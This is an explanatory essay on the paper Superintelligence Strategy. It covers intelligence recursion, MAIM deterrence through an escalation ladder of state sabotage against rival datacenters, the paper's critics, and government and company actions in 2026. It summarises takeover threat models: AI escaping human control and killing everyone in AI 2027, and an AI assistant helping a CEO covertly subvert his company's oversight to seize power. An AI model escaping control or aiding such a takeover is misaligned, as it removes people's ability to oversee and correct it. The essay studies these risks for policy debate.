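# Superintelligence Strategy and the view that states will decide the course of AI takeoff

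## The paper, its authors and the threats it describes

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, is a policy paper on artificial intelligence and national security. It addresses who will decide what happens if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a question that for a long time occupied mainly AI researchers. The three authors expect governments to decide. They reason that a state facing a rival on the verge of overwhelmingly powerful AI would regard the rival's project as a danger to its own survival and would try to stop it. Another common answer is that the decisions will fall to the executives and researchers who control the most advanced models at a handful of companies.

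Superintelligence Strategy defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system existed when the authors were writing. They are concerned with takeoff, the field's term for the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and with what governments would do to each other during it.

### The authors in 2025 and since

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in the first week of March 2025, in a short version and a longer "expert version" that the authors revised that April. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, identified the three authors as Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco,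 and Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers. Hendrycks also advised Scale AI, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a symbolic salary of one dollar.

Wang's position has changed the most. In June 2025, three months after the paper came out, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI and put Wang at the centre of its AI work. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer and head of its Superintelligence Labs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. So one of the three people who argued that states will decide is now a company insider. In November 2026 Wang wrote on social media that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over fully unconstrained self-improvement. Wang added that this path is avoidable and that leaders matter more than ever, citing Meta's decision to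 delay its Muse model for months. That was a company's decision, which is slightly at odds with the paper's thesis, though a few posts are weak evidence of what Wang now thinks about governments.

Schmidt has run Relativity Space, a rocket company, since the month the paper came out (Kovac, 2026, *Ex-Google CEO’s Relativity Space selected for upcoming NASA Mars orbiter mission*). Hendrycks still directs the Center for AI Safety but stopped advising AI companies in November 2026, hours before he publicly called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. The paper had rejected a different kind of pause, discussed below.

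### Rival states, rogue actors and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues describe three threats, and the first comes from rival states. Part of it is ordinary competition, since better AI makes for a stronger economy and military. The authors worry more about a sudden break in the balance of power. A superweapon, in their usage, is a capability decisive enough to give its owner a strategic monopoly, complete dominance over all other states, including nuclear powers. A state that can still launch its missiles can do unbearable damage to an attacker, so a strategic monopoly requires a way around the other side's arsenal, for instance by locating its submarines or shooting down nearly everything it fires. Nobody has such a capability. The authors think a superintelligence could speed up all military research at once, and that a state which alone possessed one might find a way around its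 rivals' arsenals that they had no time to counter.

A rival government has reason to fear a state's superintelligence project even if the project fails. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue announcing the paper, a state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can undermine its rivals' security. If the state loses control, everyone's security suffers, including its own. Both outcomes are bad for rivals, and most of what the paper later says about sabotage follows from this.

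The second threat is rogue actors, the paper's term for terrorist groups and small pariah states. Few people have the skill to engineer a dangerous virus or break into a power grid's control systems, and most of those who have it do not want to. This shortage of expertise protects everyone else, but an AI with the knowledge of a virologist or a professional hacker would give that expertise to anyone able to run it. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are easy to copy, so no one can recall them after a theft or a public release. The great powers share an interest in stopping rogue actors, since a pandemic would cross borders regardless of which country had the better AI.

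The third threat is loss of control, which could happen in several ways according to the paper. Firms and armies could gradually hand decisions to AI because those that hesitate fall behind, until people depend on systems they can neither govern nor switch off. A single reckless or malicious person could also release an AI agent with instructions to spread and do harm. The authors give most attention to a third route, in which AI development itself proceeds outside human control.

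### Intelligence recursion

An intelligence recursion is fully autonomous AI research and development, in which many AIs design the next generation without humans. In AI-assisted research, by contrast, people still choose the experiments and judge the results. An older, related idea involves a single machine that repeatedly rewrites its own code, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues picture something more like a very large laboratory.

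"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a developer that builds one AI able to do world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human, then makes 10,000 copies. Multiplying the two figures gives the equivalent of a million researchers working around the clock, far more than the whole field employs.

A million researchers would not make progress a million times as fast, because new ideas need testing, tests need computer chips, and training runs take time. Superintelligence Strategy does not claim otherwise. It considers only a tenfold overall speedup, which would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. That is cautious given the paper's own numbers, since it discounts nearly all of the extra labour. The tenfold figure is still an assumption, used to illustrate what such a speedup would mean rather than to predict that one will occur. If each advance kept speeding up the next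 and progress did not soon level off, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion.

Faster progress makes oversight harder. At ten times the pace, a six-month government review would start with one generation of AI and finish after the equivalent of five years' further progress. Faster progress also makes small leads large. If two states are at the same level and one starts a recursion three months before the other, it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace while its rival makes three, which leaves a gap of 27 months. The rival may catch up if it starts a recursion too, but for a while it faces an opponent more than two years ahead and cannot be sure what that opponent will do. This is how a recursion could lead to a strategic monopoly, and why a government might want to start one before it knew how to keep it under control.

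### How much risk a government would accept

Hendrycks and colleagues think competition could lead a government to go ahead with a recursion even if it thought the recursion might escape human control. They recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", which ranked defeat by the enemy as worse than nuclear war. Officials who reasoned the same way about AI might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was to come second.

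A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone being a fanatic. Suppose losing control counts as a loss of 1 and living under a rival's strategic monopoly as a loss of ½. The government believes that if it holds back, there is an even chance the rival will start a recursion. It also believes that whoever starts first settles the matter, and that the danger of losing control, *p*, is the same for both. Starting first then has an expected loss of *p*. Holding back has an expected loss of ½ × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × ½], because the rival may go ahead and may lose control as well. The two are equal when *p* is one third. Below that, the government does better by its own estimate to start, even at a risk of 30%. If it is certain that the rival will go ahead, starting first looks better at any risk short of certainty, because holding back would leave the danger from the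 rival in place.

*Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to the paper, J. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton, a physicist senior to him in the project, what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton put the limit at three in a million. The scientists calculated a lower risk, and the test went ahead. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk from AI near that limit, but they do not expect good intentions to be enough while the race lasts.

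The comparison is more useful for setting a limit on risk than for measuring the risk. The physicists could calculate whether the air would burn from known facts about nuclear reactions, but no comparable calculation exists for the chance that an AI of a kind nobody has yet built will escape control. Two governments could sincerely accept Compton's limit and still disagree about whether a given project met it.

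### The strategies the authors reject

Superintelligence Strategy argues that three existing proposals fail to deal with these threats. The first is to impose no restrictions. Its supporters oppose compulsory safety tests for AI companies and export controls on chips, and they favour the open release of model weights, because they think rules slow innovation and let China win. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that this would give dangerous capabilities to both rivals and rogue actors. Wide distribution is fairly safe if AI helps defenders more than attackers, as the supporters maintain. That claim has some merit for software, because the same AI that finds a flaw can help to repair it. It is much less plausible for engineered viruses, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine and get it to millions of people.

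The second proposal is a voluntary moratorium, in which the major powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests showed a hazardous ability such as advanced hacking. The authors object that hazardous abilities are exactly what militaries want. They add that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

In November 2026, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. He made exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, and companies could go on selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks explained that he had once favoured narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years and a blunter intervention was now necessary. This was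 a change from 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy*, of which he was lead author, treated a halt mainly as an aspiration. The paper's objection was to a halt that relies on trust between rival powers, so the two positions are compatible if something other than trust enforces the pause. Another panellist, the Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak, objected that enforcement would take a surveillance state.

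The third proposal is a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would gather chips and leading researchers in one place and aim for a strategic monopoly. When the paper came out, a congressional commission had already proposed such a programme, in November 2024, and in March 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project", as Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) recounts. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would detect the project before it was finished, not that it would fail technically. A giant computing site is visible to satellites and open to attack, and a government that expected it to produce either domination or a runaway AI would be unlikely to wait for the result. The original Manhattan Project was kept secret, at least from the countries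 the United States was fighting.

There is some tension between the last two objections. The authors reject a moratorium because states could cheat unseen, but they reject a Manhattan Project for AI because everyone would see it. If other states can see a project well enough to attack it, they should also be able to inspect it. Part of the answer is that a satellite can show a data centre but not what is running inside it, and suspicion may be enough to provoke an attack without being nearly enough to sustain a treaty. The other part is that the authors distrust promises that are not backed by force. They would probably accept a halt that states were afraid to break, and the strategy they propose is close to that.

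The proposed strategy has three parts. The first is deterrence, in which states hold back from bids for AI dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage such a project. The authors call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The second is nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors. The third is competitiveness, in which a state uses AI to strengthen its economy and military, with a secure supply of chips, but without bidding for monopoly.

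## How deterrence by sabotage is meant to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rival governments can keep each other from bids for AI dominance without signing a treaty first. Their argument has four steps:

1. A rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether the rival kept control of it or lost it.
2. The projects that could produce one are large, visible and fragile, so other states can find them and disable them.
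3. Governments that feel endangered will therefore threaten to disable such a project, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
4. A government that expects this has little to gain from a bid for monopoly, and holds back.

The danger in step 1 remains even if the builder has good intentions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Nobody could hold the United States to that promise once it had a strategic monopoly. Even its allies would have reason to worry that it might lose control of the superintelligence.

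For step 2, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developing a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The saboteur also does not need a good AI programme of its own. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece published the week the paper came out, Hendrycks and Schmidt name Vladimir Putin as a leader who has little chance of getting superintelligence first but might still threaten sabotage to stop someone else. A would-be monopolist therefore has to worry about every government capable of sabotage, any one of which may be able to disable its project.

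### One case on the escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of responses, from mild to severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one for maiming attacks, their term for any state action to disrupt or disable a rival's AI project. A hypothetical case illustrates how a government might use such a ladder. Country A is building an enormous datacenter complex, and its leaders plan to start an intelligence recursion there in a year. Country B is eight months behind.

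B begins with espionage, using its intelligence services to find out how good A's models are and what the complex is for. This damages nothing, and A may never notice. B would probably do this anyway, since intelligence services routinely spy on rivals' technology. B could stop there if it learned that A only wanted to sell AI services to businesses.

They learn about the recursion instead, and B moves on to covert sabotage. A's project starts to go wrong in ways that look like bad luck, and falls some months behind schedule. Neither government has to admit to a confrontation. However, A's leaders may blame their own engineers and miss the warning.

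When A recovers and carries on, B launches an overt cyberattack that disrupts the complex, and tells A's government that the attacks will end when A abandons its plan for a recursion. A's leaders now know that B is serious, but they also have to decide in public whether to give way.

The next rung is a physical attack on the datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues include it because some leaders might think it less dangerous than the risk of one country dominating or destroying the world, though they doubt that anyone would need to go so far. The rung above that is broader hostilities, in which B threatens things A values that are unrelated to AI, or turns to the military threats that great powers already make against each other.

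Ideally, B never has to escalate. If A's leaders can foresee the whole sequence while the complex is still being planned, they have reason to drop the recursion and use the chips for something B can tolerate. Hendrycks and Khoja think the escalation ladder would be useful even against a government determined to press on. That government would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and everyone else could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate after repeated warnings.

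The roles are interchangeable. In the TIME piece, China leads and approaches a recursion, and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese datacenters.

### Why a project could not simply be protected

A's obvious response is to move the complex underground. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, this takes three to five times as long as building above ground and raises the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A site that would take two years to build above ground would take six to ten years underground. A rich state might be able to afford this, but it could not recover the lost time, and its rivals would keep building above ground. The chips might also be out of date before the site opened.

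B would also be able to see the digging. It could attack during construction, or announce that it would treat the construction itself as a bid for dominance. A finished bunker would still need staff, software and electricity, so spies and hackers would have ways in. Rock mainly protects against missiles, which Superintelligence Strategy treats as the part of the ladder least likely to be used.

### Keeping the standoff stable

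A threat to sabotage a rival's most valuable technology could easily start a war by accident. To reduce that risk, Hendrycks and colleagues propose, among other measures, that governments discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that none mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja would reserve the severe threats for especially risky activities, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone.

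Another measure is to build datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks explained the idea in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja. Nuclear planners first targeted each other's cities, then shifted towards military bases, a practice known as city avoidance. Likewise, an attack that cuts off a datacenter should not cut off the hospitals nearby.

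With inspections, states would rely less on spying. Superintelligence Strategy suggests that AI systems could assist the inspectors, which might let a government keep its other secrets while showing that it was not running a recursion. The threat of sabotage gives each side some leverage to demand inspections.

The most unusual proposal is that states should leave their own AI projects open to attack. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. A state with a working shield could have struck first without fearing retaliation, so each accepted some vulnerability on the condition that the other did too. By the same reasoning, a heavily protected AI project would look like preparation for a bid for monopoly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects could withstand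 cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

Adding sabotage to the previous section's calculation shows how much the decision to race depends on this vulnerability. As before, losing control counts as a loss of 1, a rival's strategic monopoly as a loss of ½, and *p* is the chance that whoever runs a recursion loses control of it. Suppose each side can disable the other's recursion nine times out of ten, and a side whose project is disabled loses 0.1. Starting first has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × *p*. Holding back, even when the rival is certain to try, has an expected loss of 0.1 × [*p* + (1 − *p*) × ½]. Holding back is better at every value of *p*, whereas without sabotage, starting was better if the rival was certain to try.

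If both sides harden their projects until sabotage works only half the time, a government that is sure its rival will try is better off starting whenever *p* is below 80%. Deterrence also depends on the builder losing something when its project is disabled. Otherwise, sabotage would shrink the expected losses from starting and from holding back by the same factor, leaving the government's choice unchanged.

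### Security against terrorists but not superpowers

Deliberate vulnerability seems to conflict with the strategy's second part, nonproliferation. To reconcile the two, Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies need information security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not necessarily a superpower.

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks argued that security good enough to stop a superpower would take many years to build and would damage AI companies, which might have to dismiss their Chinese researchers and put everyone else through security clearance. He said American AI was already "basically an open book" to China, and that more secrecy would make the situation less stable because a rival that cannot see into a project has to guess what is happening there. He compared this openness to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let each other's unarmed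 aircraft photograph their territory.

Under MAIM, AI companies' largest investments would stay open to foreign spying and disruption as a matter of national policy, and their own government would have a reason to discourage them from fixing these weaknesses. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate about MAIM, Delaney writes that a government that prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should build datacenters in remote places and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity.

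If another superpower stole the weights, that might even help the balance. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* counts such theft as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. But the theft would also create a second copy for terrorists to steal, and whoever held it would have to guard it.

A deeper problem with the security target is that it assumes a lasting difference in skill between terrorists and superpowers. The paper itself expects AI to give expert hacking ability to people who lack it. Companies will then need stronger defences to keep out the same terrorists, and eventually those defences may keep out superpowers too. States could then keep their AI projects vulnerable to each other only by agreeing to inspections or some other way to interrupt a project.

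### What already exists and what states should preserve

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM is already the default, and that states should preserve it and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the descriptive claim with the normative one. A commenter on their article agrees that the paper could have been clearer, and offers a sensible way to separate the two. On this reading, the descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and have reasons to do so. The normative claim is that states should keep it that way even as technology changes, for instance if training comes to need fewer chips or can be spread across many sites.

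The descriptive claim about MAIM is stronger in some places than in others. Superintelligence Strategy calls MAIM the default, but its list of questions and answers describes the regime as coming into existence soon. In the TIME piece, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect it to "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought in these terms.

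The weaker versions are easier to defend. The means of sabotage existed in 2025, but they deter a government only if it expects an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime under the name "Threat of Sabotage", but calls it only a possible default and expresses considerable uncertainty about whether it would arise or last.

Delaney tries to quantify the descriptive claim, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that China will use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months, and if that happens, 60% likely that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The inputs are personal judgments, and the result estimates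 the chance that MAIM will visibly restrain the United States, which is a much stronger claim than that the means of sabotage exist.

Someone could accept the descriptive claim and reject the normative one. For example, an American government might expect China to attack its datacenters, and so harden them and threaten severe retaliation, an alternative that Wildeford and Delaney discuss. A government could also doubt that MAIM already exists but want to build it because it considers a race worse. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prepare the means for attacks on datacenters, including better espionage and cyberattack capabilities, because a threat that can't be carried out would not deter anyone. They say they are not calling for the attacks themselves.

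### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM alludes to MAD, mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because any attack would bring devastating retaliation. The paper compares the two at some length. Both rest on shared vulnerability, and in both a state gives up a chance at supremacy because of how its rival would respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja stress in their reply that MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens preemption, in which a state disables a project before it can produce superintelligence. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On this account, MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who was responsible, because sabotage disables the project whoever carries it out. Sabotaging a rival's datacenter also leaves the rival able to sabotage yours, whereas a nuclear first strike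 might destroy the missiles needed to retaliate.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if an act succeeds, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. MAD relies almost entirely on punishment, while preemptive sabotage is mostly denial. But Superintelligence Strategy warns in its conclusion that a state seeking a strategic monopoly can expect a "retaliatory response", and the TIME piece mentions preemptive sabotage in one paragraph and provoking retaliation in the next.

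The looser wording may come from the nuclear analogy. It also fits part of the ladder, because a threat against something other than the AI project is a threat of punishment. If MAIM works by denial, a state has to be able to stop the project in time. Punishment can make the builder regret the project afterwards, but that is little use against an opponent who already has a superintelligence, so the argument for MAIM depends mostly on preemption.

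Some attacks may also be part of MAIM's normal operation. A nuclear exchange would mean that MAD had failed, but a limited cyberattack could help maintain MAIM by showing an AI builder what its rival won't tolerate. The authors and their critics disagree mainly about how well this would work when red lines are uncertain and sabotage is imperfect.

### A slow recursion under supervision

Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect MAIM to last as long as MAD has. They want it to hold for "some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. Governments would begin with the spying and cyberattack capabilities they already have, use them to press for transparency, and gradually replace the spying with inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly says that, with some changes, a regime of threatened sabotage resembles a global off switch, under which countries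 monitor each other closely and can halt dangerous work.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to rule out superintelligence for ever. They envisage an eventual intelligence recursion that proceeds slowly under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreement to share the benefits. Hendrycks told Frazier that any such recursion would come "much later on".

Both conditions address the fears that lead states to sabotage. Shared benefits and joint supervision would reduce the danger that one country dominates the others. A slow pace would give people time to examine each generation of AI before it designed the next. The governments involved would still need to decide who runs the project and what evidence of safety is enough to continue, and they cannot settle either question by threatening to disable datacenters.

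## Why the paper expects governments, not company insiders, to decide

Private companies are building the most advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several of these companies' efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence, but they expect governments to determine whether any succeeds.

The argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* takes two premises from MAIM: a superintelligence would threaten every state that did not control it, and governments can find and disable any project large enough to produce one. It makes little difference whether the builder is a government or a company. China would have no more reason to trust an American chief executive with overwhelming power than an American president, and the president might not trust the chief executive either. The third premise is that governments will recognise the danger in time to act. If all three premises are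 true, no company can complete a takeoff that a major power is determined to prevent.

On this view, governments would decide the course of AI even if company insiders stopped developing it. Superintelligence Strategy dismisses both "voluntary industry pauses" and efforts to keep governments out of AI, because governments would still want AI for military advantage.

Company insiders could not decide the outcome by acting alone either. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast MAIM with the "pivotal act", an older idea in which whoever first has a sufficiently powerful AI, possibly a private group, uses it to take one drastic step that prevents a disaster. The usual example is melting all GPUs, the chips that run AI, so that nobody can build a superintelligence that escapes control. Intelligence agencies can already hack datacenters and cut off their power, so they could act before a private group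 had an AI capable of such a step.

### The power to stop a project and the power to direct it

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that governments would have a veto. If the Chinese government could disable any recursion that an American company started, it could insist that the company not start one, or perhaps bargain for a slower one. But that power wouldn't let it choose the training methods, the AI's values or the customers who get access. Company insiders would still make those choices unless their own government took over.

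Each major power can stop a dangerous project on its own, which makes such a project less likely to go ahead. If three governments each have a 50% chance of recognising the danger and stopping the project, and their judgments are independent, the chance that none of them stops it is ½ × ½ × ½, or about 13%. But their judgments may not be independent. If officials everywhere regard AI as an ordinary commercial product, all three governments may miss the danger together, and the chance that none of them stops the project could be close to the 50% it would be with only one government.

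Separate vetoes also give the most influence to the most fearful government. Two governments might let a careful company proceed, but their approval would do little to protect the company if a third was about to attack its datacenters.

### A scenario in which insiders decide

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has written scenarios in which company insiders have much more power. Its *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is about a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings. In one, the AIs have different goals from their developers, escape human control and kill everyone. In the other, the US government combines the leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers help make its AI controllable. The resulting superintelligence serves a committee of company leaders and government officials, giving them power over humanity's fate.

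The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a variation in which the chief executive takes power alone. An AI assistant with knowledge of the company's development process helps him find where he could subvert it and still deny responsibility if something went wrong. As the White House begins to understand how fast AI is advancing and calls for oversight grow, he tries to hold officials off by talking about slower progress and the race with China. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

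These are guesses, as the tenfold range suggests. But the scenario works even if the company is weaker than the state, as long as officials don't use their power until it is too late. The chief executive persuades them to wait by appealing to the same rivalry that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to get governments involved.

Foreign governments would be harder to persuade. China would want to stop an American recursion whoever controlled the result, so a chief executive who needed one would still have to worry about Chinese sabotage. The paper's argument is weaker against a takeover that uses AI that looks too ordinary to alarm anyone abroad.

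In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues also hope for delay, and MAIM might provide it. But foreign sabotage can do little to spread power among a country's own companies.

### What governments would do at home

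At home, a government can use law as well as force, and Superintelligence Strategy proposes many tasks for it. Under nonproliferation, it would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officers would visit datacenters to check that no chips had gone missing. New firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could let the chip estimate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks. That is usually precise enough to identify the country, so the chip could shut itself down if someone had smuggled it across a border.

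Superintelligence Strategy proposes that the government help protect model weights by letting companies run stricter background checks on their staff and sharing what it knows about hackers. It also proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any AI with the abilities of an expert virologist. Developers would have to let the government test their safeguards, because much of the knowledge about weapons of mass destruction is classified.

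However, Superintelligence Strategy argues against requiring AI companies to have a licence to operate, as nuclear plants do, because good practice can change every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. It suggests liability instead. If someone used a company's AI to make a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume that the company was partly responsible. This would give companies a strong financial reason to improve their safeguards, by whatever means they thought best.

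Superintelligence Strategy also proposes measures to make a country more competitive. When the paper was written, the West depended on Taiwan for its best AI chips, and many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10% or more. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want subsidies for domestic chip factories. They also want a supply of drones that doesn't depend on Chinese parts. They would give AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, legal duties similar to people's. An agent would have to avoid lying, be loyal to its user, and take reasonable care not to harm the public. Each agent would have an identifier linking it to a person or company that the courts could hold responsible.

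*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this approach light-touch and prefers it to nationalization. The approach leaves most daily decisions to the companies, including what to train and which parts of their research to automate.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a full-speed intelligence recursion would probably escape human control, but they propose no law requiring a company to get permission for one. Their closest proposal is a chip feature that would require authorisation before anyone could link chips into larger clusters or switch them from running models to training them. They list deterrence as the response to the threat of losing control of a recursion. The main restraint on an American company planning one would then be the threat of sabotage by the Chinese government. If the American government wanted to avoid that sabotage, it would have to restrain the company itself, and the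 authors say little about how.

### Whether governments will recognise the danger

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will understand the danger well enough to act on it. Leaders would need to be very confident about superintelligence before threatening a rival over it, and it is far from certain how quickly AI would become a decisive military advantage. Governments are also used to seeing model training as legitimate and a missile strike on a datacenter as an outrage, which makes it harder for them to act.

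In a separate review, Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be watching closely and still be taken by surprise, because spies can find out what a company is building more easily than they can predict how that technology will affect the balance of power.

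Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies don't need much persuading, because their job is to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Many American national security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it safest to assume that Chinese analysts are just as alert. The two also expect habits to change, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

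This answer is more convincing about analysts than about leaders. An agency can routinely watch a company and prepare a cyberattack, but political leaders must decide whether to risk a war over what it finds. The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than it looks, because ideas about nuclear weapons changed after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the weapons could do, and superintelligence might come without a comparable warning.

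American leaders are paying attention to superintelligence. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and by December 2026 President Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Task Force". Critics in 2025 could not count on this much recognition. But these leaders might not stop an American company, because a government that takes superintelligence seriously may also want to develop it first.

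In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis argues that private development could make this worse. Officials may let companies keep developing superintelligence because they fear that any intervention would ruin the country's chance of winning. A bid for monopoly could then happen just because the government left its companies alone.

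Delaney acknowledges a similar problem with his own analysis, which treats the United States as a single decision-maker even though many independent companies make the key decisions about AI. He defends the simplification by arguing that the government will probably get more involved if China starts attacking AI projects. That seems right, but it suggests that until the first attacks, the people deciding whether to start a recursion would not be responsible for avoiding a war, and deterrence might not affect their decisions.

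### Which officials, and what say for the public

If governments decide, it matters which officials do, and in the United States intelligence officials have a large part. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. In his view, no other federal agency has the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities. Jay Clayton, who oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence, leads the president's task force.

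Such secrecy is normal in national security, but it makes public control difficult because voters can't judge a decision to reject a model if they never hear about it.

Hendrycks and colleagues make two proposals that would give ordinary people a role. One is a citizens' assembly, whose members would deliberate and vote on what they valued. Developers would train AI to replace the values it had picked up in training with the assembly's preferences, and update it as those preferences changed.

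The other proposal would give each person a unique key to a share of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. The authors worry that a government could share out the wealth from automation and later take it back. People with keys could withhold computing power, much as workers can now withhold their labour.

Neither proposal would give the public a say in whether to build superintelligence. The assembly would influence the values of an AI that someone else had decided to build. The keys might provide leverage, but only if they covered much of the computing power that companies and armies relied on and the government honoured them.

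Elections may matter more. Delaney expects the American government to be accountable enough to voters at the crucial moment to prefer a settlement with China, because voters would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. That would give voters influence over whether the country fights, but not necessarily over what companies build.

### Who held the power in late 2026

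On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The decision was at the company's discretion, but it is also the kind of voluntary pause that Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss, and one estimate supports them. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project calculated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

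On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Insiders would then set the pace together, but without a way to check compliance, their agreement would have the same weakness as a moratorium between states.

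The companies disagreed about basic questions that summer. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting open-weight models. Three days later, in July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, so he, at least, did not think voluntary action was enough.

The best evidence of state power comes from cryptography. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team working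 closely with the agency.

VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied, but Reuters reported the same day that all three had, as Faisal (2026) recounts in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November.

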